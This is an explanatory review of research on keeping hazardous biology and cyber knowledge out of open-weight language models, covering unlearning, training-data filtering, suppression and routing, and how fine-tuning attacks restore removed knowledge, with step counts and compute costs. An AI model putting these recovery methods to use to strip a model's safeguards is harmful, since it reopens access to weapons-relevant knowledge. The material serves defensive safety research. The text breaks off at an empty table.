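# How hard dangerous knowledge must be to recover before a model's weights are released

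## What it means for knowledge in a downloadable model to be hard to access

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic on a very long list of numbers, called its weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Whatever the finished model can state about history, chemistry or computer security comes from the weights, and anyone with a copy of them has the model.

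Some companies keep a model in-house, and others offer it through a chat application or a paid programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", although most of these releases leave out the training code and data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second International AI Safety Report. Open weights let researchers and small firms study and adapt systems they could never afford to train.

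Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets whatever the model has learned, including knowledge that could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Before releasing the weights, a developer therefore has to ask how hard that knowledge must be to recover. There is no agreed answer. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, observed that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

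### Why publication is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have replaced the copies on other people's machines.

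Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual users. A determined person can still find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. Copies can spread even when the original release was restricted. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Meta gave its first Llama model only to applicants who accepted its terms, but copies soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

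Releasing a model's weights also removes the usual protections around a commercial model. A company that runs its own model can filter every request and answer, watch for patterns of abuse, and ban the accounts responsible, because users can reach the weights only through the company's software. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without that software. Henderson and colleagues mention that users could remove the filter that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code. A licence that forbids misuse still applies, but enforcing it requires first finding the offender.

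A developer may still be able to monitor some uses of a model after releasing its weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that some users rent a copy from a hosting company, which can see which model it is running and could cooperate with the developer on monitoring. Users who want to avoid monitoring can run the model on their own computers instead. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore treats the public release of the weights as the critical point, because the developer can no longer correct a mistake after that and the only protections left are those built into the weights.

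### Where a safeguard can sit inside the weights

The most common safeguard is training the model to refuse. After the main training run, the developer trains the model further on examples of harmful requests paired with polite refusals. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge. A recovery attack is any modification of a released model meant to restore knowledge that the developer suppressed or left out. If the model was only trained to refuse, the attack only has to undo that training. Attackers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data.

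Unlearning goes deeper. It is training, again after the main run, that aims to suppress the knowledge itself. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe a method called CUT that shows how this works. It adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

CUT's forget term pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice in the subject. The retain term penalises any change in its activity on harmless text, and the number α sets the balance between the two terms. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, CUT lowered accuracy on a set of four-choice biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Average accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but scores on two of those subjects, introductory virology and computer security, fell sharply.

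To undo unlearning, a recovery attack must restore knowledge whose traces may still be in the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tests how much knowledge several unlearning methods hide without removing. Li and colleagues proposed the unlearning method CUT mainly for models that a company keeps on its own servers, and they state that it does not prevent relearning in models with downloadable weights.

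Data filtering acts earliest: the developer leaves text on a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. It first checked every document against a list of keywords, and a small language model then judged the documents that matched. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and dropped every document that matched, about 8% of the main training text. To recover the knowledge from a filtered model, an attacker must teach it the subject afresh, which requires text on that subject as well as computing.

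With both filtering and unlearning, it is hard to decide where the dangerous subject begins. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of a developer who could try to block dangerous chemistry by removing all high school chemistry, but would ruin the model for ordinary purposes. The line is even harder to draw in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers study much the same material. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists such side effects among the reasons unlearning cannot be a complete answer for knowledge with both good and bad uses.

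A user can also supply the knowledge a model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer along with each question, and the models answered well. This matters less if the user could have found and read the passage unaided. Human experts search a specialist literature better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues report knowing of no test of whether a large model trained without a subject is at a similar disadvantage when it can search. Until someone runs one, it is hard to say how much protection filtering offers when a model has a search tool.

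### The standard that no model can meet

The strictest demand would be that the knowledge is absent from the weights and that no amount of work can put it there. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) gives a formal version of the second half, under the name "strong resistance":

f(M_t, D) ≤ φ for every t

Here M_t is the protected model after the attacker has trained it for t steps on harmful data D, f is a score for how harmful the result is, and φ is the highest score the developer will accept. The condition is hard to meet because it applies for every t, so the safeguard must hold against an attacker with an unlimited training budget.

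The same training that taught a model ordinary biology can teach it any other subject, given enough text and computing power. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that practical defences can at best make the work "sufficiently onerous".

The *Immunization* paper suggests cryptographically locking the weights so that nobody can change them without authorisation, but if the lock held, the model would no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense. Casper and colleagues discuss related schemes, such as tying a model to particular secure hardware, and regard them as stages before open release because the user cannot run the full model independently.

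An attacker can always discard the downloaded weights and train a new model, so no safeguard can make dangerous knowledge harder to obtain than it would be by starting over. Henderson and colleagues aimed to reach that limit by making harmful adaptation so difficult that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". In practice the limit is often much lower, because an attacker can switch to another model of similar ability with weaker protection.

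### Three lesser standards

What remains is a matter of degree, and three ways of setting the degree are in play.

One way to define "hard to access" is to set a minimum recovery cost, meaning the computing, data, skill and time that a recovery attack must take, in stated units. In the notation above, the recovery cost in training steps is the smallest t at which the score f rises past φ. Recovery can also be measured up to the parity point, where the protected model performs as well in the dangerous domain as an unprotected twin. Henderson and colleagues were early to propose raising recovery costs. In a small experiment, they largely prevented a language model from being adapted to guess a person's gender, while it still learned to classify professions. The choice of unit matters a good deal. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens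 of dollars.

A developer can instead aim for resistance to a stated attacker budget, meaning the money, computing, data and skill that a test assumes the attacker has. The *Immunization* paper calls this "weak resistance": the attack is possible but too expensive for the attacker in question. Such a claim is easier to test, because the tester can stop when the budget runs out without learning what success would have cost. It is only as good as the assumed attacker, however. Zhang wants developers to write that assumption down before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance, and to cover six attributes:

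- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the dangerous field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time

Tse and colleagues sort possible attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools up to groups with resources like the developer's own. But when weights are open, a single skilled team can strip the model's safeguards and publish the result, after which ordinary users need only download it. A budget based on the typical misuser is therefore too low wherever someone more capable has a reason to share a stripped model.

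The remaining approach is to assess the difference the model makes rather than the strength of its safeguard. Marginal uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task over what public sources already allow. Marginal risk is the danger that releasing one more model adds, given the models already available. Writers often conflate the two. Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper did much to establish the idea of marginal risk, defined it relative to both closed models and older technology such as web search. In 2024, they reviewed past studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most had not measured it.

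Distinguishing the two matters because their baselines move differently. Each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison, so a series of small steps can each pass while the total danger grows. Bengio and colleagues also raise this problem. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel make a similar complaint about OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. That decision rested on a finding that the model was no more dangerous than others already available, a comparison the paper calls "a moving target".

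An example with invented figures shows how much the standards' results can differ. Suppose a regulator requires a recovery cost of at least $10,000. A small model whose only safeguard is trained refusals fails, because $50 of fine-tuning removes them. Yet if its biology is no better than what a student finds in a library, its marginal uplift is close to zero and publishing it does little harm. A far more capable model, whose filtered training data raises the recovery cost to $100,000, passes. It withstands a lone attacker with $5,000 but not a group with $250,000, and once that group has restored the knowledge, the model gives help that no public source or earlier model can match.

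### Harmless questions in place of dangerous ones

Applying any of these standards requires measuring how much dangerous knowledge a model can produce. Researchers can't safely publish an exam on building weapons, so they test proxy knowledge, which is harmless knowledge close to a dangerous subject. Most recovery experiments use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark by Li and colleagues. Specialists wrote its four-choice questions about precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge, and other experts checked them and removed anything sensitive. The original paper lists 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them in biology. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning technique, lists 1,273 for biology, so scores from different years are not always based on the same set of questions.

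Li and colleagues tested whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. They used 122 biology questions that they had removed from the public set as too sensitive and kept as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that unlearning removes both kinds of knowledge together. It does not show whether retraining a model to restore its public scores would also restore the more sensitive knowledge, because the comparison included no models retrained this way.

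Li and colleagues argue that a low exam score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one that passes may still be unable to assemble facts into a working plan. A low score is weaker evidence for an open-weight model after unlearning, since the knowledge may be suppressed but still recoverable.

A model can also get some questions right by exploiting the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, nearly twice the rate of random guessing. They therefore made two stricter subsets. One keeps 868 questions, after discarding those that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The other keeps 1,076 and has the model rate each answer separately, so that it cannot compare them. If a recovery attack raises the ordinary score but not the stricter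 ones, the model may have learned little beyond how to exploit the format.

Even a clean score on a multiple-choice exam measures only factual recall. It can show when a protected model matches an unprotected one, which is what a recovery cost or an attacker budget requires. It can't measure marginal uplift, which compares people who have the model with people who don't, because the exam tests only the model.

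## How much retraining it takes to restore removed knowledge

In most recovery experiments, researchers fine-tune a safeguarded model on text about the missing subject and record its test scores as training goes on. The better experiments also include an otherwise identical model without the safeguard, so researchers can tell when the attacked model reaches parity with it. They measure the length of the attack in steps or tokens. A step is one update to the weights, made after the model processes a batch of examples, and a token is a word or piece of a word.

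Training steps are a more common unit but a worse one, because the number of examples per step varies so much. O'Brien and colleagues collected the longest fine-tuning attacks from ten earlier papers that tried to draw biological knowledge out of protected models. One attack ran for 3,000 steps with one example per step. Another ran for 500 steps with up to 128 examples per step, so it may have used about twenty times as many examples. In four of the ten papers, the longest attack was 20 steps or fewer.

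### Unlearning and how quickly it came undone

Most of the early defences were forms of unlearning, and three methods come up again and again. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, comes from Li and colleagues and has the same two-part structure as their CUT method. It lowers this quantity:

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here h(x) is the activity in one of the model's middle layers as the model processes a text x, and h₀(x) is the activity in the same layer of the original model. The first term pushes the activity on hazardous text towards a random direction u, scaled by c, so that later layers receive noise instead of useful information. The second term has the same purpose as in CUT.

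Circuit breaking also preserves the model's activity on harmless text. On harmful text, it trains the model until its activity is at right angles to the activity that text used to produce. This is meant to scramble the processing so thoroughly that later layers can't use the result.

TAR, a method by Tamirisa and colleagues, repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights to make the next attack less effective. Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models used the same idea.

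Attackers could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred training steps, and often within a few dozen, according to O'Brien and colleagues' summary of the field. One explanation comes from Jain and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model keeps. If unlearning also adds a wrapper, an attacker only has to remove it, which takes far less training than teaching the model the subject.

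The attacker may not even need text on the removed subject. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied the unlearning method RMU to a 14-billion-parameter model, which lowered its accuracy on the cybersecurity part of the WMDP exam from 58.3% to 47.9%. One pass of fine-tuning on harmless text alone then raised accuracy to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar with circuit breaking, which quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles.

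Chen and colleagues think the location of the change matters more than its size. Fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text activates the input that the weight multiplies. Changes to weights whose inputs are active on hazardous text but largely inactive on harmless text should therefore survive an attack that uses only harmless text. Their method sets such weights to zero. Cybersecurity accuracy fell to 42.9% and was 41.7% after the attack, but the model's MMLU score also dropped from 78.8% to 66.8%. By the same reasoning, the protection should weaken if the attacker has text on the missing subject. In a separate test with invented facts, recovery was two to three times larger when the attack included those facts along with harmless text.

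In a control experiment, researchers added random noise to the model's weights and then ran the same attack. The cybersecurity score did not rise, because the noise had removed almost no knowledge for the attack to restore. A score that stays flat under attack can therefore make a method look like a robust safeguard when it has removed very little.

In the broadest comparison so far, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing, they tried 40 versions of the attack and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than 10%. They rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for full and specific compliance. All 21 models scored at least 0.74 under their worst attack. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights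 led to an average score of 0.82, barely below the 0.84 for the most effective attack. Researchers also reported in May 2026 that simple attacks defeat added defences of this kind.

TAR was a partial exception, lowering the worst score of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.12. But before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on the general exam, compared with 45% for the undefended one. It lost some of those points by ignoring the required answer format and the rest by answering wrongly. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR into three models themselves, it lowered the average score on one from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

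The same study shows that results can depend heavily on the assumed attacker budget. With a specially tuned version of a defence called Booster, one model scored 0.07 after an attack limited to 64 steps in which 2% of the data was harmful, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Under a full-strength attack, every version of the defence ended at 0.82 or above, so a developer who tested only the weak attack could have wrongly reported that the defence worked.

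*TamperBench* measures whether a model still refuses requests but doesn't test whether it still has dangerous knowledge. Its results therefore provide little evidence about safeguards meant to keep a model from having that knowledge, but they are strong evidence against any safeguard that relies on refusals.

### Filtering whole documents

Data filtering should be harder to reverse, because it leaves no hidden knowledge to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest public test of this idea. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying what the filter removed.

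The first stage of the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the documents on the target subject, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The second stage could then unflag some of the harmless ones.

The strong filter skipped the second stage throughout. The weak filter skipped it for the first 500 billion tokens but used it for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text. Before any attack, the models scored as follows on the two stricter versions of the WMDP biology exam and on MMLU:

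| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the harder format, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, showing almost no knowledge of the filtered material. They kept nearly all of their general ability. To check whether unfamiliarity with exam questions explained the low scores, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on the format. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

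The attack was much longer than earlier ones. The team fine-tuned each model on two passes through 24,453 scientific papers about the target subject. The training covered 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They ran the attack four times per model, twice changing all the weights and twice training a small set of added weights, and averaged the results.

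The paper describes the filtered models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps, which is the length of the attack, not the number of steps needed to recover the removed knowledge or reach parity. It plots the scores during the attack but states no final percentages in its text. "Resistant" here means that the filtered models held out better than the models with circuit breaking, by more than a factor of ten according to the team. It does not mean that the scores stayed where they began, or that another 10,000 steps would have had no effect.

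The starting scores also limit what the attack could have shown. The strongly and weakly filtered models scored only eight or nine points below the unfiltered one on the multiple-choice version, and ten to twelve points below it on the other. An attack would have to raise the score by only that much to match the unfiltered model, which itself scored poorly on the subject, so matching it would take little knowledge.

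Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. This is perhaps the clearest evidence in the paper that filtering and unlearning leave a model in different states. If the filtered models had still held the knowledge in hidden form, this training might well have brought some of it back.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding circuit breaking, which made the models more robust to attacks through the prompt and their internal activity but improved resistance to fine-tuning slightly at best. No combination withstood fine-tuning when the attacker also supplied a passage with the answer. The team then tried teaching the models false biology, reasoning that an attacker would have to correct the errors first. This mostly failed, and in many tests it raised the models' scores. They suspect that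 even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. In a side experiment, the team attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. A model needs specific documents to learn an obscure laboratory fact, but it can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. This is fairly good news for keeping dangerous knowledge out of models, though developers can't rely on filtering to preserve refusals.

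### Filtering single words

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long article because of one dangerous paragraph or keep the paragraph along with the rest. A model can learn from even short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in otherwise English documents.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) mentions this case as a reason to filter token by token. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them ignorant of medicine while leaving their knowledge of biology alone. They chose medicine because models this small are too weak to show any dangerous ability, with or without a filter. A small classifier marked each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. In the milder version, the model could still see the medical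 tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the stricter version, called removal, they also replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering in models with 521 million parameters. They varied how much each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the token-filtered models kept more of their ability in biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

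The paper's most striking number is 7,000. It is easy to mistake this for a recovery cost, so its definition is worth spelling out. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts a text by its loss, where lower is better. Rathi and Radford took the medical loss of a filtered model and worked out how little computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = (computing used to train the filtered model) ÷ (computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss)

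Token removal slowed the largest model's learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold. After its full training run, the model was about as bad at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both figures measure how slowly a model learns medicine from text with the medicine cut out. An attacker would instead use medical text, from which the model learns much faster.

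Rathi and Radford measured recovery separately. They fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until its medical loss matched that of the matching unfiltered model, and counted the tokens this took. They give the results relative to RMU, an unlearning method that already had a reputation for being easy to undo. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after the milder token method, and 13 times as many after token removal, which had produced the 7,000-fold slowdown in pretraining.

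The 1.5-fold advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the more than tenfold advantage over later safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two teams used different subjects, filters, model sizes and competing safeguards. One team measured exam answers and the other measured text prediction. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences, so it would be unwise to quote any single multiple as the benefit of filtering.

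Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, to recover the removed knowledge, whichever safeguard they had. Filtering's lead over unlearning grew with model size, partly because RMU, an unlearning method, weakened fastest.

### Pushing the subject out during the main training run

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of the removed subject but does nothing to stop it from learning that subject later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether a developer could use the discarded text to make later learning harder. They again chose medicine as the subject to suppress, and trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters.

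They began with a deliberately wide filter. It ranked documents by medical content and removed the top fifth of the training text, which took out 99% of the medical documents along with a good deal of other material. Ordinary training then ran on what was left. After every 50 ordinary steps, the program inserted one suppression step on the most medical of the removed documents:

θ ← Update(θ, ∇L_F(θ); c·η)

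Here θ is the model's weights and η is the current learning rate, which sets how far an ordinary step moves them. The factor c enlarges the suppression step, usually fivefold. L_F is the log of the probability the model gives the correct next token of a medical text. A suppression step lowers this probability, which ordinary training raises. The ordinary steps that follow repair most of the damage to other subjects, because they keep training the model to predict text on those subjects.

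Training programs keep a running record of recent adjustments and use it to shape the next one. Glarou and Jaggi found it essential to keep separate records for ordinary and suppression steps. When both kinds of step shared a record, medical ability looked far more damaged at the end of training, but nearly all of that extra damage vanished within the first few steps of an attack. Biology also suffered badly. Suppression adds only about 2% more computing, but the second record increases storage needs during training by between a third and a half.

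To measure the recovery cost, they fine-tuned each model on medical research papers from the PubMed database and counted the tokens until its loss on unseen PubMed papers matched that of the unfiltered twin. For each model they searched for the attack settings that reached this parity point soonest. These are the counts, in millions of tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression (DETER) |
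|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the retraining needed to recover the removed knowledge from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, or about twentyfold. In the smallest, the increase was threefold. This is the most encouraging trend in the literature on tamper resistance, since nearly every other safeguard has stayed equally effective or weakened as models grew.

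The absolute numbers are much less encouraging. Each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is about 51 steps. With filtering alone, recovery took two or three. Glarou and Jaggi say that these budgets are small and that every method they tested reached parity within the attack. The twentyfold ratio is also slightly larger because its denominator, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone, fell slightly as the models grew.

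An attacker might compare the training needed to recover the knowledge with the training needed to build a model from scratch. Larger models train on more text. With suppression, recovery took about 0.017% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest. So the safeguard became stronger in absolute terms as models grew, but it came no closer to the point where starting over would be the better option.

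The damage outside medicine was modest. At 1 billion parameters, loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than in the unfiltered twin. Loss rose by 0.59 on biology questions, the subject closest to medicine, and by 4.09 on medical questions. The other methods raised biology loss by 0.44 (filtering alone), 1.01 (token filtering) and 1.13 (RMU). At this size, suppression was gentler and token filtering heavier to keep general performance comparable, so the last row of the table is not strictly comparable with the earlier rows.

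A developer can make the removed knowledge somewhat harder to restore by accepting a larger loss in other abilities. When suppression began only after 60% of the training run, with the steps packed closer together, restoring the knowledge in the 521-million-parameter model took 16 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, instead of 13.5 times, but performance on biology fell further. Stronger suppression also helped up to a point, after which general performance kept falling and the number of tokens needed hardly rose.

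A model's performance before an attack is a poor guide to how much retraining it takes to restore the removed knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, RMU damaged medical answers more than suppression did, yet the attacker needed only about one-fourteenth as many tokens to reach parity. A developer who reports only the model's performance at release therefore says little about how hard the knowledge is to recover.

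#### Parity on one test is not parity on another

The table counts the tokens a filtered model needs to predict PubMed papers as well as its twin. Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on medical questions at that point, and the filtered model still did worse. At 521 million parameters, the attack had not improved its answers. Its loss on the questions was 1.37 above the twin's before the attack and 1.54 above once it matched the twin on PubMed papers.

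A likely reason is that models learn the style and vocabulary of research papers quickly and the facts slowly. If so, the 0.10 million tokens in the table mostly measure how much training it takes to write like PubMed, and recovering the knowledge itself takes more. For the model with suppression, loss on medical questions fell during the attack from 5.33 above the twin's to 2.32 above, but this model was also still well behind the twin at the parity point.

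This may explain much of the gap between three steps here and 10,000 steps in the work of O'Brien and colleagues. It also means that an estimate of the retraining needed is incomplete unless it names the test used to define recovery. Answering questions is the closer of the two kinds of test to what a misuser would want from a model.

Suppression has a smaller advantage on that test. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models to 8 million and 16 million tokens. The suppressed models stayed worse at medical questions than the models with document filtering alone. By the end, the models with token filtering did as badly as the suppressed models, although they had reached parity on PubMed text many times sooner. Glarou and Jaggi say token filtering and suppression could be combined, but they left that to later work.

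Glarou and Jaggi's results also disagree somewhat with those of Rathi and Radford. Rathi and Radford found that, at 1.8 billion parameters, recovering the knowledge took about nine times as much retraining after token removal as after document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only 2.2 at 1 billion. Their models were smaller, and their document filter was far more thorough, so token filtering had less left to remove. The two papers' results for RMU differ only because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model already trained on filtered data.

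### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

Another approach tries to control where in the model the dangerous knowledge goes, rather than keep it out. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed this method, called gradient routing, in 2024, and Igor Shilov and colleagues developed a version called SGTM in 2025. The developer reserves some of the model's parameters for the dangerous subject. When the model trains on a document about that subject, the program blocks changes to all other parameters, so whatever the model learns from the document ends up in the reserved ones. The developer deletes those parameters before release.

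Routing is attractive because the labels need not be perfect. If a filter misses a document, every parameter can learn from it. With routing, the model may use the parameters already reserved for that subject to learn from an unlabelled document, in which case deleting them removes that knowledge too. Glarou and Jaggi describe SGTM as robust to adversarial fine-tuning and sometimes better than filtering when labels are poor. They did not include it in their own comparison, so there is no figure for it comparable to those in the table above.

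With this method, one training run could also produce both a complete model, which the developer keeps on its own servers, and a reduced one for release. Filtering would need two runs. But once the reserved parameters are removed, the released model is in much the same position as a filtered one, because anyone who has the weights can still train it on the subject.

### Small models, harmless subjects and attacks by the defenders

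These pretraining experiments all used models far weaker than the ones that raise concern. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it could answer about half of the standard biology exam. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 72.4%. A more capable model might infer missing facts from what it knows about neighbouring subjects, or learn more from each page of an attacker's text. But it might instead separate subjects more cleanly and so be easier to protect, as the trend in *DETER* hints. That trend rests on four model sizes with one training run each, so it can't be reliably extrapolated to a model a hundred times larger.

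The subjects tested are also stand-ins for dangerous ones. Medicine is a broad field with an enormous open literature, so an attacker who wants to restore a model's knowledge of it can download as much text as he likes. A dangerous subject is narrower, and good text on it may be scarce, which would make the knowledge harder to restore. But restoring a narrow subject may take only a few missing facts, and a model that has kept all the surrounding science might learn those quickly. None of the experiments can show which effect is larger.

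O'Brien and colleagues used the same collection of papers to derive the filter's keyword list, train its second-stage classifier and retrain the model in the attack. The collection includes papers from which specialists had written the exam questions. This helps the defender, because the filter targets exactly what the exam covers, but it also helps the attacker, who receives the exam's own sources already sorted. Outside the study, an attacker would have to find and select the material, and the filter would have to handle text that its designers had not seen.

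Finally, the people who built each safeguard also designed the attacks on it. They had good reason to try hard, and some clearly did. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest attack settings against every model, and O'Brien and colleagues ran by far the longest attack of its kind. But when one attack fails, another may still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs give a lower bound on the worst case, and that other kinds of tampering would probably recover more knowledge from their models.

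Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, reviewed published unlearning defences. Developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked these defences, the best withstood several hundred steps.

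## What recovery costs in money, data and skill

A few hundred training steps can take a minute or a day, depending on the size of the model and on how much text goes into each step. What an attacker pays for is computing, and a standard rule of thumb gives the amount a fine-tuning run needs:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

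The cost of a given number of operations is that number divided by the chip's effective speed and multiplied by its rental price. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate this for the H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Training never reaches top speed, so they assume 34% of it, a little below the 38–43% that Meta reported for its Llama 3 models. They assume a rental price of $4 an hour. At these rates an H100 performs about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), so each exaFLOP costs about $3.30.

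### Undoing a filter on viral proteins

The same study, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and several other institutions, applies this conversion to protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The model learns to fill in masked letters, and a model that does this well can also estimate how a mutation will affect the protein. The team trained models from scratch using a popular design called ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

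They filtered the training data at four nested levels. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms (4.8% of all sequences). The second removed only viral proteins (0.9%). The third removed only proteins from viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells (0.26%), and the narrowest removed only those from viruses that infect humans (0.11%). They also trained a model on unfiltered data at each model size. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered model and the models with the two widest filters.

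Filtering out viral proteins weakened the models' predictions about viruses, as intended, and the effect was greater in larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Across 31 sets of viral measurements, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 at 650 million, with no clear loss in smaller models. Another test measured how well the models predicted which distant parts of a folded viral protein touch each other, and the largest model's score fell by 2.8 percentage points.

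Filtering barely changed performance on non-viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting non-viral mutations, but only 36% as much at predicting viral ones. This agrees with Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering out medical content also worked better in larger models.

The loss was very uneven across viruses, however. Retroviruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the 3-billion-parameter model's decline in predicting masked letters, and were the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. The unfiltered models performed best on this family, so their performance on it had the furthest to fall. A filter can therefore look effective on average but barely reduce a model's ability to make predictions about a particular virus.

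To measure the recovery cost, Maiwald and colleagues retrained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, for up to 5,000 steps and 1.31 billion tokens. They counted a model as recovered once it matched its unfiltered twin. Because they tested the models only at intervals, each cost is a range:

| Model size (parameters) | Masked letters (exaFLOPs) | Price | Mutation effects (exaFLOPs) | Price |
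|---|---|---|---|---|
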